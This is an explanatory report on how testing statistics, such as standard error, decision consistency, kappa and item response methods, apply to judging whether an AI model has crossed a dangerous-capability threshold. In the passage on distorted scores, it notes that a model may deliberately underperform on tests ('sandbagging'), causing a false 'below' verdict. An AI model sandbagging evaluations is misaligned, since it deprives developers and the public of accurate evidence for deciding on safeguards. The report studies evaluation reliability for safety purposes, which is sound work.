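# Decision consistency and misclassification risk near AI capability thresholds

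## What is decided when an AI model is tested against a capability threshold?

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model needs stronger safeguards. The abilities are dangerous ones, such as helping a person with little training make a biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computer systems without a human operator. Developers define the thresholds in published safety policies and test new models against them before release. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found twelve companies with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

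Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs each threshold with the safeguards Anthropic plans for itself and a stricter set that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches a "High" threshold, and even during development for one that reaches a "Critical" threshold. OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without added protection may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It ties these levels to security against theft of the model and to protective measures in deployment.

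The test result informs a company's decisions about safeguards, further development and deployment. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical abilities in a coming model, Astra. By September 1, after more tests, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. With suitable tools and access, Astra can work on its own against a wide range of well-defended systems, discovering flaws that nobody knew about and turning them into working attacks. This conclusion led to stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind treats a model that reaches none of its capability levels as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment.

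### Threshold, cut score and observed score

A capability threshold is usually a description with no number in it, so strictly speaking a model cannot score above it, though people often say that one has. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, includes no test or percentage. A model reaches it if it can give "novices" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 would give them.

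Nobody can check such a description directly, since that would mean letting novices build weapons. Developers therefore use stand-ins, such as questions on how to troubleshoot the laboratory processes involved. For each stand-in, somebody has to choose a cut score, which is the test score at which the capability threshold counts as reached. A driving licence works the same way. Drivers must be able to drive safely in traffic (the threshold), the theory test requires perhaps 43 right answers out of 50 (the cut score), and a particular candidate gets 45 (the observed score).

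The companies' terms are confusing here because they call their cut scores thresholds too. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are levels of performance on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. Google DeepMind has "alert thresholds", which can draw on expert assessments as well as test results. Anthropic commits to less, writing that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

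The observed score is the model's score in one run, meaning one complete execution of the test under fixed settings. Comparing it with the cut score gives a provisional verdict, which people at the large developers then review. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the test results together with all other evidence, including doubts about how sound the tests were. A score on the wrong side of the cut gives reviewers misleading evidence, but they may still reach the right decision. The closer the model is to the threshold, the less likely the other evidence is to correct the error.

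One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, includes a number, but the number alone does not decide whether the threshold is met. A model generation can meet it if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, provided that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, reported METR's calculation that figures in Anthropic's unredacted August risk report imply a factor of 1.97, just under 2. According to Zinner, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, while most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models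 and its overall rate of progress.

### True score and standard error

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 tasks on Monday and it solves 47. On Tuesday the developer gives it 100 new tasks of the same kind and difficulty, under the same settings, and it solves 55. The model has not changed. Some of Tuesday's tasks happened to suit it better, and language models usually generate answers partly at random, so the same model can solve a task once and fail it the next time.

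A model's true score is the average it would get over endless repetitions of equivalent tests under the same conditions. Nobody ever observes this score, and "true" means only that it is free of chance. If the developer prompts the model clumsily or withholds tools it needs, the true score will understate the ability the threshold describes. Elicitation is the testers' term for the prompting, tools and training that bring out a model's best performance, and OpenAI regards the result of any single round of it as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

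How far chance alone typically carries an observed score away from the true score is the standard error. For a test on which each task is either solved or not, there is a simple formula, provided that the tasks are a random draw from a large pool and that success on one has no bearing on success on another:

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

Here *p* is the model's true score as a share of tasks solved, and *n* is the number of tasks. With 100 tasks and a true score of 50 percent, the standard error is 5 percentage points (own arithmetic). About two in three observed scores fall within one standard error of the true score, and about 95 in 100 fall within two, so a score anywhere from 40 to 60 percent would not be unusual for this model. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 10 points. Reducing it from 5 points to 2.5 takes 400 tasks, because the standard error shrinks only with the square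 root of the number of tasks.

### Two ways to be wrong

A verdict can be "above the threshold" or "below the threshold", and the model can in truth be either, which gives four combinations. In this report, "positive" means a verdict of "above the threshold", as in medical testing. A score exactly equal to the cut score counts as above.

| | Model in truth above the threshold | Model in truth below the threshold |
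|---|---|---|
| **Verdict "above"** | Correct: a model that needs stronger safeguards gets them | False positive: a model gets safeguards that it does not need |
| **Verdict "below"** | False negative: a model that needs stronger safeguards goes without | Correct: no stronger safeguards, and none needed |

A developer can tell only which row of the table its model is in, not which column. Test statisticians deal with this by using the model's true score in place of the truth, so a model belongs in the left-hand column if its true score reaches the cut score. This makes the problem calculable, but it assumes that the test and its cut score capture the threshold properly.

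The convention needs stating because it differs from everyday language, in which a model that "passes a safety test" sounds like good news. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which presented the first version of Google DeepMind's policy, describes protective measures for a model that "passes" the company's early-warning tests, meaning that the model showed the worrying ability. "False positive" also has a second meaning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses it for harmless requests that a safety filter blocks by mistake, which is unrelated to where the model stands relative to a threshold.

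The same document also shows that a model gets a separate verdict for each threshold. Anthropic reached a positive verdict on whether Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reached a negative verdict, "with some uncertainty", on whether the model could replace the rare experts a team would need for a novel weapon. If the negative verdict is wrong, it is a false negative.

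### From ranking people to classifying them

The statistics for errors of this kind come from education. For much of the twentieth century, test theory was used for selection. A university with 500 applicants and 50 places wants to know who the best 50 are, and a good test for that purpose would rank the applicants in much the same order if they took it twice. The classical measures of reliability capture this consistency. They depend on differences between the people tested, because there is no order to reproduce if everyone is alike.

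By the early 1970s, some American schools were using programmes in which pupils worked at their own pace and moved to the next unit once a short test showed they had mastered the last. The teacher needed a yes or no for each pupil. If all thirty pupils in a class have learned fractions and score between 18 and 20 out of 20, their order within that range is mostly luck. The test will therefore look nearly worthless by a measure designed for ranking, even though it classified every pupil correctly.

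Hambleton and Novick (1973), in *Toward an Integration of Theory and Method for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, treated the test as a means of making a decision. They asked whether giving it twice would put the same person on the same side of the cutoff, and they included the losses from the two kinds of wrong decision in the calculation. Their paper is a starting point for the statistics of mastery testing, which is meant to classify people by whether they have reached a standard, not to rank them.

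AI models are tested both against each other and against fixed standards. Public leaderboards rank models, so it matters whether one model beats another by a point. A capability threshold is a fixed standard, and testing against it means deciding whether a model has reached that level. The model's rank doesn't matter, since every model on the market could be above the threshold, or none.

### The dangerous error changes sides

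A board that licenses pilots worries most about licensing someone who cannot fly, which is a false positive in the table. The opposite mistake, failing a competent candidate, is unfair and means some months of delay and a second fee for that person, but it does not endanger passengers.

With dangerous capabilities, the greater worry is a false negative, which means that a model able to contribute to mass casualties reaches the public without the protection that the developer's own policy requires. A false positive also does real harm, because it creates unnecessary work for the developer and unnecessary restrictions for users. Anthropic concedes, for example, that the filters on Fable 5.1 will keep blocking some benign or borderline requests.

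A false negative is also harder to notice than a false positive. Safeguards cost money, so after a false positive somebody has a reason to ask whether they are necessary. After a "below" verdict, little further work may follow. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the Safety Advisory Group to recommend no further action when a model's scores stay under the indicative thresholds. Google DeepMind lists monitoring after release among its sources of information, which could reveal a false negative, but only once the model is in use.

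Advice on setting cut scores for examinations has to be reversed for AI. A cautious licensing board raises the cut score so that only clearly competent candidates pass, whereas a cautious AI developer lowers it so that a model triggers an alert while still somewhat below the capability threshold. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are designed to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment, and the company calls the gap between the two levels a safety buffer. How large the buffer should be depends on how much worse a missed alert is than a false one.

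Exam candidates try to do well, and dishonest ones cheat to score higher, which produces false positives. An AI model's score tends to be distorted downward, which produces false negatives. This happens when the developer puts too little effort into elicitation or when the model underperforms on purpose. OpenAI tracks "sandbagging", its term for a model's ability and propensity to respond to a test in a way that differs significantly from its performance under real conditions. In both settings, the typical distortion favours the error that the examiner fears most, although an AI model can also score too high, for instance after seeing the test questions in training.

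### A model that solves 52 tasks out of 100

A hypothetical model solves 52 of 100 tasks on a test with a cut score of 50, so it is classified as above the threshold. The margin is two tasks and the standard error is about five (own arithmetic, from the formula above), so a model with a true score of 48 or 56 could easily have produced the same result. If the model had failed three more tasks, it would have been classified as below the threshold.

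Whether a verdict is right is a separate question from whether a second, equivalent test would repeat it. Suppose a model is judged to be above a threshold of 50. If its true score is 51, the verdict is right, but a second test could easily give a score of 48 and reverse it. If the true score is 49, the verdict is wrong, but a second test may well lead to the same verdict.

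## How are wrong and inconsistent verdicts measured?

Whether a verdict is right and whether a second test would repeat it are both matters of probability, and for a single model one formula covers them. On a test with many independent tasks, a model's observed scores scatter around its true score roughly in the shape of a bell curve, and the standard error describes how wide the curve is. The verdict goes wrong when chance carries the observed score across the cut. If the true score lies at a distance *d* from the cut score, then approximately

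probability of a wrong verdict = Φ(−d / SE)

SE is the standard error, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. That share is 16 percent at a distance of one standard error and 2 percent at two.

Decision consistency can also be calculated from the probability of a wrong verdict, *e*. Two independent tests agree if both are right, with probability (1 − e)², or both are wrong, with probability e², so decision consistency is the sum of the two. Brennan and Wan (2004) use the same sum for a single examinee in *A Bootstrap Procedure for Estimating Decision Consistency for Single-Administration Complex Assessments*, but with the probabilities of passing and failing. The results below are for a test of 100 independent tasks with a cut score of 50 percent (own arithmetic).

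| True score | Distance from the cut, in standard errors | Probability of a wrong verdict | Probability that two tests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 0.4 | 34% | 55% |
| 55% | 1.0 | 16% | 73% |
| 60% | 2.0 | 2% | 96% |

At a true score of 52 percent, a single test gives the right verdict about two times in three. Two tests are both right in 43 percent of cases and both wrong in 12 percent, so they agree 55 percent of the time, hardly more often than two coin flips would. When they do agree, their verdict is right 78 percent of the time, which is more often than a single test's verdict (own arithmetic).

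The formula is approximate because real scores come in whole tasks and a score of exactly 50 counts as above the cut. An exact count shows a small asymmetry. A model with a true score of 55 lands below the cut about 13 percent of the time, while one with a true score of 45 reaches it about 18 percent of the time (own arithmetic). Similar curves exist for more elaborate theories of test-taking. In *A priori reliability of tests with cut score*, Magnano, Tannoia and Andrà compute one exactly for the Rasch model, in which the chance of solving a task depends only on the person's ability and the task's difficulty.

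In practice, the observed score usually stands in for the unknown true score, and Brennan and Wan point out that two different questions then arise: how often two new tests would agree with each other, and how often a single new test would confirm the existing verdict. For the model that solved 52 tasks, two new tests would agree 55 percent of the time, and one new test would confirm the verdict of "above" 66 percent of the time. Both figures assume that the true score is 52. If the developer knows nothing else about the model, the true score is uncertain by about five points, and the chance of confirmation drops to about 61 percent (own arithmetic), because both the original score and the new one then contain random error.

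### Close calls need many tasks

Suppose a developer wants the probability of a wrong verdict to be no more than 5 percent. The true score then has to lie at least 1.645 standard errors from the cut, because 5 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point. Putting the formula for the standard error into this condition gives the number of tasks:

n = 1.645² × p × (1 − p) / d²

With a cut near 50 percent, testing a model 5 percentage points from the cut takes about 270 tasks, a model 2 points away takes about 1,700, and a model 1 point away takes about 6,800 (own arithmetic). Halving the distance quadruples the number of tasks because the formula uses the square of *d*. These figures assume the tasks are independent. A model tends to pass or fail questions about the same laboratory procedure together, so ten such questions count as fewer than ten independent tasks. A developer can use fewer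 tasks than the formula gives by choosing ones that are especially informative around the cut.

Developers don't know the distance in advance, so they can only choose the smallest distance that matters to them and design the test for it. For a model exactly at the cut, no number of tasks is enough, because *d* is zero and the probability stays at 50 percent.

Manufacturers have the same problem when they approve suppliers. They measure a few dozen parts and calculate an index called Cpk, which is the distance from the average measurement to the nearer tolerance limit, divided by three standard deviations. A common rule is to approve the process if the index is at least 1.33. Jiang and Yang (2026) proved in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* that the probability of approval near this threshold follows the same Φ formula in large samples. If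 the true index is exactly 1.33, that probability approaches 50 percent as the manufacturer measures more parts. More measurements only narrow the range around the threshold in which approval is uncertain, in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

In their simulations with 32 parts, an ordinary sample size, a process whose true index lies within 0.05 of the limit gets the wrong verdict more than 30 percent of the time. Jiang and Yang then took 880 real product dimensions, each measured on 32 parts, and drew 5,000 random resamples from each dimension's measurements to see how often the verdict changed. For at least half of the dimensions, it practically never did. But for about 8 percent, the less common verdict appeared in more than 20 percent of the resamples, and for about 5 percent, it appeared in more than 30 percent.

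The resampling starts from the measurements the manufacturer happened to get, so it can show which approvals were fragile but not which were wrong. About a third of the dimensions failed a check for the bell-shaped distribution that the index assumes, but excluding them barely changed the share of dimensions near the limit. I put more weight on the pattern than on the percentages, which come from a single dataset.

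### Agreement in a group

A school that tests 300 pupils wants one figure for how consistent its verdicts are. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of pupils who get the same verdict on two equivalent tests. Raw agreement can be high even when a test is worthless. If 90 percent of pupils pass each time and the two results are unrelated, 81 percent would pass both tests by chance and 1 percent would fail both, which makes 82 percent agreement.

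Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pc) / (1 − Pc)

*P* is the raw agreement and *Pc* is the agreement expected by chance with the same pass rates. Kappa is 0 if the two verdicts agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. In the example, a raw agreement of 88 percent gives a kappa of only 0.33 (own arithmetic), because 88 is a third of the way from the chance agreement of 82 percent to 100 percent.

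Raw agreement and kappa often move in opposite directions when the cut score changes. Brennan and Lee (2006), in *Correcting for Bias in Single-Administration Decision Consistency Indexes*, calculated both measures for a simulated group that solved an average of about 13 tasks on a 20-task test. With the cut at 3 tasks, where nearly everyone passes, agreement was 99.9 percent and kappa was 0.07. With the cut at 15, agreement fell to 73 percent and kappa rose to 0.43. Lee (2005), in *Classification Consistency and Accuracy Under the Compound Multinomial Model*, found the same pattern in a real science test. Agreement was lowest where the most pupils had scores near the cut, while kappa was generally higher there.

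So neither figure depends only on the test. Kappa has a particular weakness in mastery testing because it treats the pass rate as given, while a fixed standard doesn't determine how many people pass. If everyone in a class has learned fractions and passes both tests, chance agreement is 100 percent and kappa is undefined, because its formula gives zero divided by zero.

Classification accuracy is the percentage of pupils whose verdict matches the one their true score would give. Errors are either false positives or false negatives, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how many there are of each. Two tests can both be 90 percent accurate even if one produces only false positives and the other only false negatives.

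Robert Brennan and Michael Kane proposed a different kind of index in 1977. They called it Φ(λ), where λ is the cut score and the Φ has nothing to do with the bell curve:

Φ(λ) = [true-score variance + (mean − λ)²] / [true-score variance + (mean − λ)² + error variance]

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, measures how widely scores spread. According to the documentation of Lertap 5, a test-analysis program, the index is based on squared error. A pupil therefore counts for more the further their true score is from the cut, whereas raw agreement counts every changed verdict equally.

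Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between people. If a large group averages 50 points out of 100 with a standard deviation of 12, on a test with a reliability of 0.85, the total variance is 144, of which 122.4 is true-score variance and 21.6 is error. Φ(λ) equals the reliability, 0.85, when the cut is at the mean, and rises to 0.925 when the cut is at 62 (own arithmetic). A school can use Φ(λ) to judge how dependably the test measures distance from the cut, but it is not the probability of a wrong verdict for anybody.

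### Estimating consistency from one test

Schools rarely give the two tests that these measures seem to require. *Comparing the Correctness of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory* (Gundula, 2012) lists the practical obstacles: equivalent tests are hard to write, people who retake the same test may remember their answers, and some do not come back. From the 1970s on, statisticians therefore worked out how to estimate the result of a second test from the first. This is possible because one test contains many small trials. If a pupil solves 14 of 20 tasks, the score shows roughly how able the pupil is and, if the tasks are independent, how much a score at that level would vary.

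Such an estimate covers only variation within one sitting. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that the investigator has to decide what counts as a repetition, for instance new tasks, another day or different markers, and that no choice is correct for every purpose. If the chosen repetition includes another day, a figure from a single sitting will usually be too favourable.

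Huynh Huynh's 1976 method assumes that each person's observed scores follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a weighted coin. It also assumes that true scores across the group follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, set the curve's shape, and their values come from the mean and spread of the observed scores. For 100 tasks with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 12, *a* and *b* are each about 9.9 (own arithmetic). The method then calculates how often two tests would agree, how often they would agree by chance, and kappa. *Statistical Inference for Two Reliability Indices in Mastery Testing* (Huynh, 1979) added standard errors to show how precise these estimates are.

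The curve is the method's weak point. In *A Cautionary Note on Estimating the Reliability of a Mastery Test*, Wilcox showed with real data that the model can fit poorly, which can seriously distort the estimate. For example, if some pupils in a class have mastered the subject and the rest have barely started, the distribution has two humps, and a beta distribution cannot have two humps between its ends. Wilcox also found that the calculation can produce impossible values for *a* and *b* when the group's scores differ less than chance alone would make them differ, as they may in a class where everyone is about equally good.

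Michael Subkoviak's alternative method estimates each person's true score, uses it to calculate the probability that the person would get the same verdict if tested twice, and averages these probabilities over everyone. It still assumes that a person's scores follow a binomial distribution, but it assumes nothing about how true scores are distributed across the group.

The hard part is estimating the true scores. Subkoviak suggested using either the observed score or a "regressed" score, which pulls each person towards the group mean. Brennan and Lee showed that both distort the result, usually in opposite directions. Observed scores vary more than true scores because they include luck, so they place too many people far from a cut in the middle of the group, while regressed scores vary too little. In a simulated 20-task test with the cut at 12, the correct agreement was 77.5 percent, but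 observed scores gave 80.2 percent and regressed scores gave 74.9 percent.

Their remedy is to pull scores towards the mean by a smaller amount, so that the estimates spread exactly as widely as the true scores:

estimated true score = (1 − √r) × mean + √r × observed score

Here *r* is the reliability. In the group with a mean of 50 and a reliability of 0.85, someone who scored 60 gets an estimate of 59.2, compared with 58.5 from the regressed score (own arithmetic). In the simulated test, the corrected method gave 77.6 percent, almost exactly the right answer. But Brennan and Lee generated the data from Huynh's model, so the simulation does not show how well the correction works when that model fails. In the 2005 paper, Lee recommends the correction for group averages but advises against it for a single person, because it would bias that person's score towards the mean.

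Both methods treat tasks as random draws from a large pool. Large differences in difficulty may do less harm than expected. *Effects of Item Difficulty Heterogeneity on the Estimation of True-Score* reports that, in real and simulated data, a single overall estimate per examinee worked about as well when tasks varied widely in difficulty as when they were similar.

### Livingston and Lewis: an equivalent test of simple tasks

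Many tests award part marks or give an essay more weight than a short question, and the binomial distribution does not fit them. Livingston and Lewis (1993), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*, replaced such a test with an imaginary one that consists only of equally difficult, independent right-or-wrong tasks and measures equally precisely. The number of tasks in the imaginary test is the effective test length:

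effective length = [(mean − min) × (max − mean) − r × variance] / [variance × (1 − r)]

*Min* and *max* are the lowest and highest possible scores, and *r* is again the reliability. Gundula describes the method in five steps.

1. Calculate the effective length. For the group with a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 12 and a reliability of 0.85, this is (2,500 − 122.4) / 21.6, or about 110 tasks (own arithmetic).
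2. Convert all scores to the new scale. A score of 60 out of 100 becomes 66 out of 110, and a cut of 50 becomes 55.
3. Estimate how true scores are distributed in the group, using a beta distribution with four numbers instead of two. The extra two set the lowest and highest true scores.
4. For each true score, use the binomial distribution to calculate how often the observed score would fall on each side of the cut. Comparing these verdicts with those of the true scores gives classification accuracy.
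5. Compare the verdicts on the actual test with those on a second, imaginary test of the same length. This gives decision consistency.

The effective length in the example exceeds 100 even if the real test has exactly 100 right-or-wrong tasks. If those tasks were equally difficult, reliability would be about 0.835 for a group with this mean and spread (own arithmetic). The actual reliability is 0.85, so the imaginary test needs a few more tasks to match it.

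In Livingston and Lewis's own evaluation, the estimates of accuracy and consistency were within one percentage point of the actual values in most cases. The effective length depends heavily on the minimum and maximum scores entered. If guessing makes 25 the realistic minimum in the example, the length drops from 110 to about 52 (own arithmetic). Livingston and Lewis report that the final estimates are not sensitive in this way.

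Brennan and Wan nevertheless found parts of the method rather ad hoc, and proposed building the second test by resampling. A computer draws tasks at random from those the person answered, with repeats allowed, until the test is full length. It scores this test by the original rules, notes whether the verdict is the same, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The procedure can handle complicated scoring rules, but because it starts from observed scores, its group averages have the same bias as those from Subkoviak's method.

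The choice of reliability figure also matters. KR-20 is a classical measure made for ranking, so if one version of a test is harder for everybody and more people fail, it does not account for this. Brennan and Lee therefore advise against KR-20 here and recommend a coefficient that counts such differences in difficulty as error.

### Methods that model each task

Two methods of measuring wrong and inconsistent verdicts build on item response theory, which gives each task a difficulty and each test-taker an ability on a common scale. Fuller versions of the theory also estimate how sharply each task separates strong from weak test-takers and how easy its answer is to guess.

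Lawrence Rudner's method uses the formula from the beginning of this section with estimated ability in place of the true score. It centers a bell curve on a person's estimated ability, with the standard error of that estimate as its standard deviation, and takes the area on the other side of the cut as the probability of a wrong verdict. *Classification Consistency and Accuracy for Complex Assessments Using Item Response Theory* (Lee, 2008) uses total scores instead. For a given ability, its method computes the probability of every possible total by starting with the probabilities of solving and failing the first task and adding the remaining tasks one at a time. It then adds up the probabilities of the totals on each side of the cut.

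Lathrop (2015), in *Practical Issues in Estimating Classification Accuracy and Consistency with R Package cacIRT*, applied Rudner's and Lee's methods to more than 2,800 students who had taken a 46-question test with a cut score of 27. Rudner's method gave an accuracy of 87.9 percent and a consistency of 83.3 percent, and Lee's gave 87.5 and 83.1. But when Lathrop classified the same students once by estimated ability and once by total score, 192 of them got different verdicts. Two ways of scoring can thus look equally good on average and still classify some people differently. Lathrop advises using the method that matches the scale on which the real decision is made, and avoiding total scores where people answer different questions.

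Both methods need reliable estimates of every task's properties, which usually require data from many test-takers. They also assume that the chosen model fits and, in their usual form, that the test measures a single ability. These assumptions are hard to confirm. Lee checked them on a mathematics test and a science test for the 2008 paper. One procedure indicated a single dominant ability in both tests, but another found a significant departure from this in the science test. One of the simplest models did not fit 21 percent of the mathematics questions.

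These models also normally assume that a second test's tasks would have exactly the same properties as the first's. This makes the results look better because it leaves out the luck of getting an easier or harder set. Lee and Harris conclude that estimated reliability is therefore higher than in the older approaches, other things being equal. This may partly explain a pattern in Gundula's comparison, which used school tests taken by about 128,000 pupils in Ontario and entrance examinations taken by about 6,000 applicants in Malawi. The item-response method tended to give the highest accuracy and consistency and the Livingston and Lewis method the lowest, with larger differences when the cut was near the group's mean. Each method's figures were stable across repeated samples, but that does not show which method is right.

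Estimates from different methods often differ only slightly. In Lee's 2005 paper, a science test sorted about 4,000 pupils into four categories. Livingston and Lewis's method gave 71 percent consistency and 79 percent accuracy, while Lee's extension of Subkoviak's method to tests with partial credit gave 73 and 81 percent.

### Why consistency is lower than accuracy

For a quick estimate, one can instead assume that the scores on two tests follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning that each set of scores forms a bell curve and the correlation between them equals the reliability. Brennan and Wan consider this assumption usually very implausible, but it can still work well. In a later simulation study that Lee summarises, the normal approximation and Livingston and Lewis's method were generally more accurate than the uncorrected resampling and person-by-person methods, though the corrected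 versions of those did as well or better.

For the group with a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 12 and a reliability of 0.85, a cut at the mean gives the following results (own arithmetic):

- Classification accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√0.85) / π, or about 87 percent.
- Decision consistency = ½ + arcsin(0.85) / π, or about 82 percent.
- Kappa = (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.65. Half the group passes, so chance agreement is 50 percent.

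These figures are averages over people at very different distances from the cut. Someone with a true score of 80 is almost certain to get the same verdict twice, while someone with a true score of 50 has an even chance. A developer with one model close to its cut score therefore cannot use the 82 percent to estimate that model's risk.

Consistency is lower than accuracy because it compares two scores that both contain chance error, while accuracy compares one such score with an error-free true score. In the example, two observed scores correlate at 0.85, but an observed score and the true score correlate at 0.92. Similarly, a person with a 10 percent chance of a wrong verdict on each test gets different verdicts on two tests 18 percent of the time, because either test can produce the wrong one. Lee shows that accuracy is higher than consistency for anyone who is more likely than not to get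 the right verdict. Since accuracy here means agreement with the true score, a flaw shared by all equivalent tests does not show up in either figure.

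## Do statistics made for groups of human test-takers apply to one AI model?

Most published figures for accuracy and consistency are averages over many examinees, while an AI developer has one model and one decision. It is also unclear what population the model belongs to, because few models have comparable abilities, nobody selected them at random, and many of them are related.

A group average can be high even when the verdict on the one model that matters is unreliable. Suppose twenty models take a test. Nineteen are far enough from the cut score that each has only a 1 percent chance of a wrong verdict, and the last has a true score exactly at the cut. Average classification accuracy is 97 percent and average decision consistency is 96 percent (own arithmetic), but both are about 50 percent for the last model. The same is true of real examinations. Brennan and Wan calculated an average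 decision consistency of 91 percent for 129 people who took a licensing exam, but their formula gives 50 percent for anyone with an even chance of passing.

Reliability depends even more on which other models take the test. If a test has a standard error of 5 points and the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, reliability is 0.26. If the developer adds enough weak older models to widen the standard deviation to 12 points, reliability rises to 0.85 (own arithmetic), but the standard error for the new model is still 5 points.

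*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates that a reliability statistic can vary widely even when the examiner's error rate stays the same. The examiner was an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the examinees were short science answers, which it marked against checklists of ten elements. It got 4.72 percent of the marks wrong. In simulations with that error rate, the reliability measure KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. On the real answers, KR-20 was 0.5223 with Haiku's marks and 0.5231 with perfect marks.

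A group reliability coefficient can be almost meaningless when it is estimated from only a few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated how reliably a mix of safety benchmarks distinguishes between five models. The coefficient was 0.25, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.88.

Testing twenty models would reveal less about how hard a task is than testing twenty unrelated people, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o,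 Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, although three different companies built them.

According to *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), it remains unclear whether a language model is more like an individual test-taker or a population of them. For a capability threshold, treating the model as an individual makes sense because the developer releases or withholds it as a whole.

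### Figures for one model

The objection is right about averages, but those averages are calculated from figures for individuals. Lathrop calculates each student's probability of a correct verdict and then averages these probabilities. One student scored 28 on the 46-question test, which had a cut score of 27. If all the questions were equally hard and 28 were the student's true score, the student would pass about 67 percent of the time, and two tests would give the same verdict about 56 percent of the time (own arithmetic). For the whole group, the average probability was about 88 percent for a correct verdict and 83 percent for two tests giving the same verdict.

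The Φ formula applies in the same way to an AI model, because it uses only the standard error and the distance between the model's true score and the cut score, not other models' scores. Before any model takes the test, a developer can therefore calculate how often the test would misclassify a model at each true score.

Item response theory needs other examinees to estimate each task's difficulty. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tens or hundreds of models can give much less precise estimates than a large human sample. A developer can't safely use the human estimates instead. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that psychological and educational tests are calibrated on a particular human population, and that applying them to language models will probably give invalid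 results.

Researchers are working on these problems. *Joint Estimation* combines right-or-wrong records with the probabilities that some AI models report for each answer, so that more AI models can be placed on a common scale. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) offers a faster way to fit the statistical models, since earlier applications were mostly small. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) is closest to what a threshold decision needs, because it gives a range of plausible abilities for each AI model and the probability that two AI models really differ. A developer could use it to compare an AI model with the cut score instead of a second model.

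Most of this work aims to compare models, but classifying a model against a fixed cut is more sensitive to some errors. If an error in the difficulty estimates raises every model's estimated ability equally, the ranking stays the same, but a model just below the cut may be classified as above it.

The cut score must not depend on the group either. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), which checks whether models' reports about their own knowledge are usable, takes some of its limits from theory and sets others at 1.5 and 2 standard deviations above its sample average. The sample started with 20 models, and the paper notes that the limits based on it will shift as more are added. A capability threshold set relative to a sample average would rise whenever competitors' models became more dangerous.

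### Testing the same model again

People remember questions and get tired, but a developer can start each test with a fresh copy of the model that has no memory of the last one. Brennan and Wan say that, ideally, everyone would take two forms of a test, which would make their estimation method unnecessary. This is feasible for AI models. Suppose a model takes 25 equivalent tests and reaches the cut score in 16 of them. These tests form 300 pairs, and the verdicts agree in 156 of them, so the observed decision consistency is 52 percent (own arithmetic). The developer can calculate this without assuming anything about the distribution of true scores.

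The developer would do even better to pool the 25 tests. If each has 100 tasks, pooling reduces the standard error from 5 points to 1. The separate scores are still a useful check, because if they scatter by much more than 5 points, the tasks are not independent or something else is changing between tests.

All this requires equivalent tests, and a second run of the same tasks is not one. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, separate the two sources of chance in an average score:

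variance of the average = between-task variance / n + within-task variance / (n × T)

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *T* is the number of runs of each. The first term reflects chance in which tasks are on the test, and the second reflects the model's inconsistency on any one task. More runs of each task reduce only the second term. In the paper's example, the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, and the test allows 400 runs in total. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68 percent lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

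Repeating the same tasks can therefore make a wrong verdict look reliable. Suppose a model's true score is 49, but it averages 53 on the 100 tasks in the test. If half the variance comes from differences between tasks, the average of 25 runs will have a standard error of about 0.7 points around 53 (own arithmetic). Such averages will almost always give the wrong verdict of "above". Only new tasks of the same kind could reveal the mistake, and these are expensive if experts have to write them.

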